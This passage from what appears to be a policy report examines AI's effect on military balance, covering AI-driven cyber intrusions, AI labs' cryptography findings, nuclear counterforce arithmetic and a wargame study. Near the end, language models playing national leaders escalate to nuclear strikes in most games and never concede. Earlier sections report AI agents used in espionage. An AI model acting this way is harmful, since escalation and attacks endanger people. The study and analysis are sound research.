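The law also limits the advantage of a better model. Suppose the United States and China each run a ten-year programme, and AI speeds up six years of the work but not the four years of testing and production. If American AI makes those six years of work go ten times as fast and Chinese AI five times as fast, the Americans finish in 4.6 years and the Chinese in 5.2. AI that is twice as fast therefore gains the United States about seven months. If China also cut testing and production to three years, it would finish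 first, in 4.2 years.

The United States looks weakest in production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) concludes that the American arsenal is so depleted that it can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The group estimates that China first took the lead in 2022, by about $3 billion, according to *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026).

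A lead of $6 billion is only 4 per cent, which is probably smaller than the error in any outside estimate of Chinese military spending. The United States still spends far more on defence as a whole, but more of its money goes on running the forces it already has. It is safer to say that the two countries now buy roughly equal amounts of new equipment. If so, the United States cannot count on outproducing China when it builds the equipment that AI helps it design.

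### What Claude Mythos Preview added

Hacking tools are software, so their developers don't have to wait for a factory or a test range. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the NSA later fought to keep. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing that included up to $100 million of free use. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access: defenders get a capability before everyone else.

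The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network that it thinks would take a person 20 hours. In July 2026 the British and American testers tried Kimi K3 and newer American models on what appears to be the same exercise, so the results give a rough timeline of progress.

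| Model | Date | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

On this test, which had no active defenders, Kimi K3 in July did slightly better than Anthropic's public model from February and clearly worse than its restricted model from April.

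In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw in a program and working out how to exploit a known flaw, which the announcement had treated as one skill. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, which mostly tested exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to 13). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

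The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In April, the number of serious flaws on record at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The best check comes from curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already examined with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

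The security company Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said it had not found any entirely new kinds of flaw. Both companies had early access through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real, and that the main gains in finding them were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

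### Chinese intrusions with AI

Chinese hackers have not needed a model as good as Mythos to use AI in their attacks. In late October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) that a spying group linked to China had used a program called Artex against foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. Artex uses AI agents to do work that hackers used to do by hand. According to *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. People chose the targets and stepped in when the agents reached a difficult decision.

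The number of successful attacks is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers broke into nine organisations, less than 5 per cent of the targets, and continued working inside them. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives a figure of 140 compromised targets, or up to 70 per cent. The two counts may use different definitions of success, so nine is best read as a minimum.

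Artex has no model of its own. In this campaign it ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. That spring, CAISI had judged DeepSeek's best model to be about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek was still good enough for this campaign because the agents relied on familiar techniques and often on flaws that the victims had not fixed. In one intrusion, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At an illustrative price of 30 cents per million tokens, that would cost $420.

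In June 2026, researchers found that Chinese hackers had also used an American coding tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, alongside DeepSeek against government systems in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026).

In the most serious case, The New York Times reported on 4 December that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using Artex to get into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that China routinely denies such accusations and that the officials did not make clear how much damage the breaches had done. The officials thought AI had probably allowed several break-ins in quick succession. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes offensive cyber tools, told Nextgov/FCW that attackers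 sacrifice stealth and depth when they move this fast.

That trade-off matters more to a military than to a criminal. A state preparing for war wants to get into a few well-defended networks and stay there unnoticed for years. Attacking 200 organisations in 11 days may work well for collecting documents, but it also led CrowdStrike to publish an account of the campaign within two weeks of its start. The quality of the model is likely to matter much more for gaining quiet access to a command network.

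### The weaknesses in cryptography

The clearest example of a capability missing from every ranking of commercial models became public on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, and say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards. They now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

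A weakness of this kind may not let anyone read secret messages. If breaking a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second needs about 11 trillion years. A discovery that cuts the job to 2¹⁰⁰ steps makes it 268 million times faster, but it still takes about 40,000 years. These numbers are invented and do not describe the companies' findings. Cryptographers worry about such discoveries because one often leads to another.

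*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. They had been in talks with the government since the summer.

The New York Times reported that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but adds that it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA disputes these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies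 did not mention a request in their statement, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their decision to include this view suggests that someone had proposed slowing down.

### State access and commercial quality

For several months, then, the US government knew something about the world's encryption that its rivals probably did not, because the companies were based in the US and willing to talk to the government. A ranking of the models on sale in the summer of 2026 would not have shown this advantage.

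The advantage may not last long. Two companies made such discoveries separately at about the same time, which suggests that any laboratory with a good enough model could do the same. Suppose the two companies made theirs in July 2026. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind, they would reach the same ability in January 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished replacing the old cryptography in even their own systems. If the real American lead, including unreleased models, is 12 months, Chinese laboratories would reach it in July 2027, just after that work is finished.

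Theft could eliminate the lead. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. The day before the joint statement, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found Anthropic and OpenAI still vulnerable to sophisticated state hackers. Anthropic said RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), so the findings are not conclusive.

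When the NSA publicly called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, it also revealed to Chinese researchers that there was something to find. The agency could have kept quiet and tried to exploit the weaknesses itself. It presumably decided that the United States had more to lose from them than to gain, because so much of its economy and government is online.

Access to a powerful model also doesn't give the government control over it. If the reports of a pause are right, the government had to ask for one. It has since gained more influence than most people realised. VandeHei writes that the NSA vets unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Yet Sanger and colleagues report that the administration's review process exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. The government can therefore delay an American model without reviewing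 a Chinese one that anyone can download.

Commercial success still matters indirectly, because customers of released models help pay for unreleased ones. The Artex campaign suggests that a cheap model several months behind the best is enough for ordinary espionage. State access to the strongest models seems to matter most for the hardest problems, such as finding flaws that careful people have missed for years.

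### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Better AI helps attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, the defender finds and fixes half of them, and the attacker has a 2 per cent chance of finding each one that remains. The attacker then has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. If both sides get AI that is five times as effective, the defender leaves only ten flaws and the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. The attacker's overall chance is then 65 per cent, almost the same as before.

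This example assumes that the two sides' searches are independent, which understates the defender's chances. Similar models are likely to find similar flaws, so a defender who searches first with a better model leaves fewer for the attacker to find. This is the best argument for restricted releases like Mythos Preview's. But the head start is short, since UK AISI judged a Chinese open-weight model comparable to Mythos 5 within about five months.

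The defender also has to install the fixes. Attackers can learn roughly where a flaw was from a published fix, so anyone who hasn't installed it is in more danger than before. If an organisation takes 60 days to install a fix and attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, the organisation is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, it is exposed for 59. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in exploiting known flaws. Defenders can use the same skill to confirm that a flaw is real, but they still have to install the fix.

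Staff shortages make this worse. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) cites an NBC News report that some organisations seeking emergency help after a breach were turned away. The US agency that helps protect civilian networks has lost many staff to job cuts and gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed leader. Defenders may need months to hire and clear an engineer, so they can't expand as quickly as attackers, who can run more copies of an AI agent overnight.

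Replacing weak cryptography is slower still, because it means changing every device and program that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to do this in months, but they are rich software companies that control their own systems. A military has radios, satellites and weapons with cryptography built into them, and must retest many of them after any change. New cryptography also can't protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded in the hope of reading them later.

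## Nuclear force models: whether an AI lead could disarm a rival

A better hacking tool or a faster design process gives a country an advantage that its rivals can tolerate. Destroying a rival's nuclear forces is much harder, because the attacker gets one attempt, cannot rehearse it, and may lose its own cities if a few weapons survive. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the value of winning the AI race depends mainly on whether anyone could destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

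Goldstein and Salib think that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the AI race would not "rule the world". It could still win limited wars, because nuclear threats are only believable when a country's survival is at stake. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they probably would not stop a better-armed China from expanding in the South China Sea. If the United States lost the race, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. Goldstein and Salib expect the winner to start more proxy wars, without much increase in the risk of all-out nuclear war.

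Limited and vital interests may be hard to separate neatly. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Both Washington and Beijing might accept a high risk of nuclear war over Taiwan.

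A state that could disarm its rivals could demand tribute or annex territory. Rivals that saw this coming would try to protect their deterrents in dangerous ways, such as building systems that fire automatically. Goldstein and Salib therefore consider the failure of deterrence a grave threat no matter which country leads in AI.

### The forces an attacker would face

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates the following forces for January 2026. Kristensen and Korda work with SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's weapons. ICBMs (intercontinental ballistic missiles) are long-range missiles launched from land.

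| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

China has the most ICBM launchers but keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from its missiles. The world has 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The estimates have become less certain since February 2026, when New START expired. Under that treaty the United States and Russia had to exchange data about their long-range forces.

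On these numbers, China would be the easiest of the three to disarm. It has the fewest warheads and submarines, and each of its submarines carries about 12 warheads. An American submarine carries 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, so an attacker that missed one submarine could face 80 to 100 warheads. An American lead in AI therefore threatens China's deterrent more than an equal Chinese lead would threaten America's.

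### The odds of a perfect strike

The arithmetic used earlier for 200 warheads also applies to launchers. If a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would miss one on average and would have about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. That chance rises to about 90 per cent if the chance per launcher is 99.9 per cent, and falls to 5 per cent if it is 97 per cent. China has 475 ICBM launchers, and an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would have less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all.

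This calculation assumes that failures are independent, so missing one launcher does not make the attacker more likely to miss another. Real failures would cluster. Suppose the 1 per cent risk comes entirely from one flaw that every missile shares, such as a software error. The attacker then has a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still one, but a perfect strike is much more likely, and a failed strike would leave far more launchers intact. Reliance on AI would probably make failures cluster more, because a decoy that fools an image-recognition model in one place is likely to fool it everywhere.

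The attacker also has to know its odds of success. To be 90 per cent confident that a system works at least 99.9 per cent of the time, it would need about 2,300 realistic trials without a failure. It can test a missile, but it cannot practise finding every Russian submarine while destroying every silo. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an untried operation with thousands of uncertain steps.

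### Silos

Silos do not move, so an attacker doesn't have to search for them. Accuracy matters most, because destroying each one takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argue that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, and that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief based on their article, singles out better accuracy, which makes concrete less protective, and better remote sensing, which makes arsenals harder to hide.

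Much of that progress came before today's AI. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reports that a secret American study in 1983 found that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, under generous assumptions. AI could improve guidance further, but it has less to add there than in finding moving targets.

Greater accuracy could also weaken the moral barrier to attacking. If missiles landed within a few metres of a silo, smaller warheads would be enough to destroy it and would cause much less fallout. Pimpale thinks the death toll could fall from millions to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of wars that states have been willing to start. The comparison is doubtful, because a leader who ordered such a strike would be firing hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a prediction that the rival would fire none back.

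A defender can counter a disarming strike by firing its missiles before the attacker's arrive, or by building more silos than it has missiles, so that an attacker that cannot tell which silos are loaded has to hit them all. Kristensen and Korda assign about 150 warheads to 320 Chinese silo launchers.

Carr and MacDonald, two physicists then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to Lieber and Press that improving technology does not by itself mean a dramatically new era has begun. They wanted much stronger evidence before accepting that these improvements make arms racing nearly inevitable. The same objection applies to AI, since finding more launchers in old photographs does not show that a model can find all of them during a war.

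### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. The United States has never deployed ICBMs this way because Americans would not accept nuclear weapons on their roads, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed whether an AI lead could allow a country to disarm a rival.

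AI looks well suited to finding these trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades the launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an AI model. In most public models of an attack, the attacker then bombards the whole area where a truck might be. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres half an hour after the last sighting, an area of up to about 1,260 square kilometres. Making the whole process three times as fast, so that it takes ten minutes, shrinks the area ninefold, to at most 140 square kilometres.

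The same geometry helps the defender, since doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area. Lalwani lists other simple countermeasures, such as nets over roads, movement at night or under cloud, and decoy trucks. China has about 130 mobile ICBM launchers. If it built five convincing decoys for each, an attacker would face nearly 800 vehicles. Aiming two warheads at each vehicle would use almost all of the roughly 1,670 long-range warheads the United States has deployed. AI would therefore help the attacker most if it could tell real trucks from decoys, and the defender would use its own AI to design decoys that prevent this.

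Pimpale points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep most of these trucks in known garrisons, where they are easy targets. A surprise strike during a calm period would therefore have the best technical chance of success. But Fearon thinks such a planned attack is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first. By then the trucks would already have left their garrisons, so a strike would be harder just when leaders had more reason to order one.

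### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern boats are so quiet that nuclear submarines have collided with one another underwater. AI might detect them by combining faint clues from many sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for traces of a wake on the surface. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Pimpale thinks large satellite constellations could occasionally expose submarines, which underwater drones could then follow.

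Winter-Levy doubts that this would work reliably. The drones have short endurance and few ways to communicate without revealing themselves, and the attacker would need huge numbers of them, some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years. Fearon notes that if submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, countries could move them to large lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai.

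The Cold War gives some support to both sides. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s than most people realise. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale writes that in the 1980s the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy claims only that the United States had an advantage for a while, though never enough for a disarming strike. Even if Pimpale is right, some boats would have been free to retaliate. But the Soviet Union was slow to respond, so a rival cannot count on noticing in time that its submarines have become easier to find.

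### Warning and command

A perfect strike on silos fails if the missiles have already left. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, firing when their sensors detect an attack and before any warhead has landed. The attacker therefore has to strike faster than the defender can decide, or interfere with the defender's warning or orders. China is building the systems it would need to launch on warning. The Pentagon believes China's satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

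AI could help most here through hacking, which Winter-Levy considers the most uncertain part of the subject. He expects a cyberattack to delay a rival rather than disarm it, since the missiles would still exist when communications came back. The attacker also cannot test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and a state that discovered the test might take it for the start of a war. States also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if nobody in Moscow was alive to order it. Some important American components, such as deeply buried bunkers, are easy enough to find but would probably survive a direct hit, so better AI would do little to help an attacker destroy them.

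### Missile defence

Missile defence matters because it could stop the warheads that a disarming strike misses. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop ICBMs, and Pimpale puts the chance that each hits its target at 55 per cent. If the defenders fire four at one warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.45 to the power of 4, or about 4 per cent, which leaves about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. At four shots each, however, 44 interceptors cover only 11 warheads. A single Chinese submarine carries 12, and even with the interceptors spread as evenly as possible, the chance of stopping them all is about 49 per cent.

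The results change if a first strike has already destroyed nearly all of the rival's launchers. The table below uses the earlier example of a rival with 100 launchers, each carrying one warhead. It assumes that every surviving launcher fires, that the defenders use up to four interceptors per warhead, and that all failures are independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that nothing lands, with 44 interceptors |
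|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 | 0.003 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 5 | 0.6 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | 90 per cent | 99.6 per cent |

If a strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, even the small American system raises the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from under 1 per cent to 81 per cent. This is why Russia and China object to defences that could never stop a full-scale attack. The third row would be an astonishing military success, yet the attacker would still face a 1 in 25 chance of losing at least one city.

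Decoys quickly ruin these odds. If one surviving missile releases ten convincing decoys with its warhead, the defenders have to fire 44 interceptors, four at each of the 11 objects, which leaves none for the next missile. AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data about the enemy's decoys, which the enemy can hide or misrepresent in its own tests.

Defenders can also bypass missile defences. Fearon lists underwater drones, weapons hidden near their targets in advance, and hypersonic missiles, which change course in flight. Russia has already begun to do this. In late October 2025 it said it had tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and a few days later it launched a submarine designed to carry it. Fearon links such weapons to Russian worries about American missile defences after the United States withdrew from the treaty that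 had limited such defences.

### Whether AI reverses the cost advantage

Pimpale agrees that the defender, meaning the side protecting its nuclear force, has had the advantage so far, but he attributes this to cost rather than physics. His main measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the ratio is ten to one and missile defence is uneconomic. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the ratio is one to ten, and building more missiles no longer helps the defender. Pimpale thinks a country with a large AI lead could then afford about 100,000 interceptors in space, along with the satellites and drones to find launchers and submarines.

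In Pimpale's example, the interceptor's price falls by a factor of 100. The tenfold saving that he forecasts for the mid-2030s, however, would only bring the ratio to one to one. The follower's costs would also fall as its own AI improved. Let *L* be the factor by which AI cuts the leader's costs and *F* the factor by which it cuts the follower's. Starting from ten to one, the new ratio is

10 × *F* / *L*.

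| Leader's costs fall by a factor of | Follower's costs fall by a factor of | Dollars the leader spends per dollar of missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.3 | 1 | 3 |

The leader comes out ahead only if it cuts its costs more than ten times as much as the follower does. The last row uses the saving that the space company in the previous section would make if all its research and administration became free. A rich leader can afford a bad ratio for a while, and a country that spends three times as much as its rival could keep up even at three to one. But the calculation leaves out decoys and assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. The ratio is also worse for some of the other tasks, because hanging a net over a road stays cheap even when satellites get cheaper.

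Current estimates suggest that the cost of missile defense would have to fall a long way. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's ICBMs but not Russia's. The two estimates presumably cover different designs. If AI cut the higher estimate tenfold, the system would cost $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford, so Pimpale is right that costs that low could change what governments attempt.

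Time is a bigger problem for his argument. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead to build everything, and he puts the current American lead at seven months. If the lead stayed that short, the follower would have equally good AI for most of the construction period and could watch the satellites being launched. Pimpale acknowledges that a small lead makes the project harder, but he expects one country to pull away as AI speeds up its own development. Otherwise, his scenario requires a lead several times longer than the present one.

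### A breakthrough that nobody sees

The most worrying case may require hardly any construction. Winter-Levy notes that a state could use AI to learn much more from intelligence it already collects, and that its rivals might not know. Rivals can see thousands of new interceptors, but not a better program for reading old radar images. For a while, the state might be able to find launchers and submarines that their owners still considered safe.

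Winter-Levy describes this as a race between how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. A very rapid jump in AI ability could create a dangerous period, and so could a slow bureaucracy in the threatened state. He and Lalwani think governments should prepare for a rapid jump even if they consider it unlikely. Lalwani says such a jump could change the assessment of nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy expects some limits to remain even then, partly because the attacker's own institutions would still be slow. Its military would have to test the new system, change its plans and persuade a president to trust it.

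Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had missed no hidden weapons or decoys, and finding more of the known weapons would not prove that. In the window formula used earlier, this doubt lengthens the leader's fielding delay, perhaps until the window closes.

### Limits of computation and sensing

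RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). By Fearon's account, Geist argues that some of the problems an attacker must solve are beyond any computer, even a superintelligent one. The main difficulty is sensor fusion, or working out which signals from different sensors come from the same object.

The number of ways to match detections between sensors grows quickly with the number of objects. If two sensors each detect 20 objects, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair their detections. Computers can find the best pairing for two sensors without trying them all, but with three or more sensors, no known method is both fast and guaranteed to find the best match in every case. Decoys add more objects, and an opponent can place them to create the most confusing cases.

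This does not prove that a disarming strike is impossible. A computer can often find a very good answer even when it can't guarantee the best one, and a mathematical result about the hardest cases may not apply to conditions in the Pacific on a particular day. Winter-Levy is unsure whether to go as far as Geist. But an attacker needs something close to a guarantee, so a method that usually works is much less useful to it than to a company planning deliveries.

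Geist's other point, about missing information, is harder to counter. If no sensor recorded a trace of a submarine, better analysis cannot recover its position. Fearon adds that an opponent can make some decisions at random, for example by tossing a coin in a closed room to choose a route. Even a superintelligence that knew everything about the commander could not predict the result.

These arguments assume competent opponents, which is their weak point. Fearon's conclusion applies to a state with "well-postured nuclear forces", and the Soviet submarines of the 1970s were not especially well postured. China's were in a worse position for most of their history, though China was not attacked in its first three decades as a nuclear power. The arguments show that a state can protect itself without leading in AI, but not that every state will do so in time.

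### How much damage is too much

All these models need a definition of success, and Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on it. Many academics think a disarming strike is pointless unless it destroys practically everything, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. The other school favours damage limitation, which has long been US policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think that being able to reduce the damage makes American threats more believable.

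The two schools disagree about how much an AI lead is worth. Suppose a rival has 300 missiles and better AI raises the share that a first strike destroys from 80 to 95 per cent. The number of surviving missiles falls from 60 to 15. The first school would see no important change, but the second would say AI has cut the expected damage by three quarters, and a leader who thought this way might strike first in a desperate crisis. Since the rival can't know which school the leader belongs to, it has to plan for the second.

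### The effects of fear

Deterrence can become more dangerous even if no state acquires the ability to disarm a rival. Pimpale expects that states that fear a rival could disarm them will enlarge their arsenals, give leaders less time to decide, rely more on launch on warning, and threaten one another's satellites and AI industries. Most of these reactions make a disarming strike less likely to succeed but increase the risk of accidental war.

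Winter-Levy gives examples of protective measures that create other risks. Trucks that drive faster to avoid satellites have more accidents. Submarines that communicate less are harder to find but also harder to control. If a government lets junior commanders fire without orders, an enemy gains less by killing the leadership, but more people can start a war by mistake. Goldstein and Salib imagine more countries adopting dead-hand systems, perhaps ones that launch automatically unless somebody regularly cancels the order.

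Launch on warning carries the best-documented risk. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alert to be a malfunction and reported it as one. If each country with this posture had a one in 1,000 chance every year of launching in response to a false alarm, the chance of at least one such launch over 30 years would be about 6 per cent with two countries and 9 per cent with three. The annual figure is invented to illustrate how the risk could rise if China joined the United States and Russia in adopting this posture.

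China seems to be joining them. The Pentagon has said since 2022 that China is pursuing an "early warning counterstrike" strategy, which closely resembles launch on warning. In 2025 it said China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. Kristensen and Korda report that Chinese missile units practise firing before an enemy's missiles can reach them, and that China's submarines are on nearly continuous patrol. Officially, Beijing still promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

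SIPRI says China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country, though SIPRI's estimate of that arsenal rose by only about 20 warheads during 2025. To go from 620 warheads to 1,000 by the start of 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year, and it would still have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has now. Fear of AI probably did not start this build-up, which was under way before the current generation of models, but AI gives China another reason to continue it. China already had reason to worry about accurate American missiles and missile defences. Kristensen and Korda think that preserving the ability to retaliate despite such improvements by rivals is perhaps the most important reason nuclear states modernise their forces.

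*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that fear could also affect how states use AI. The less confident a state is that it can retaliate, the more likely it should be to take risks such as automating its early warning. If it expects to lose its weapons within minutes, it has more reason to let a machine make decisions. There is little evidence for or against this so far, because armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear operations and keep most of the details secret.

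If this is right, the country that leads in AI has an interest in its rival's submarines staying hidden. Lieber and Press, by contrast, recommend that the United States improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and avoid reducing its own. Negotiation could limit the danger, but Pimpale sees little reason for a leader to sign a treaty that mainly benefits the follower. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urges the nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. He also complains that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with China or Russia since New START expired. Beijing is unlikely to give up launch on warning while it thinks American AI might find its trucks and submarines, and its growing number of missiles on alert gives Washington a reason to keep looking for them.

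## Wargames, simulated crises and surveys

Models of nuclear forces can estimate how many missiles would survive an attack, but not what leaders would do with only minutes to decide. Researchers have looked for clues by putting AI models in charge of imaginary countries, asking people to play officials in a crisis, and running surveys.

### AI models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had AI models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

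On every turn, each leader announced what it meant to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and other cities. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do. If a move involved nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would make it more extreme than the leader had ordered.

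In 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, a limited strike on a military target. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, but the figure is a share of games, and most games lasted many turns. It may also slightly overstate actual strikes, because Payne counts every move at or above that level, and two of the higher options are threats to destroy cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack.

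No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of its games in which it reached the level of a tactical strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86 per cent |
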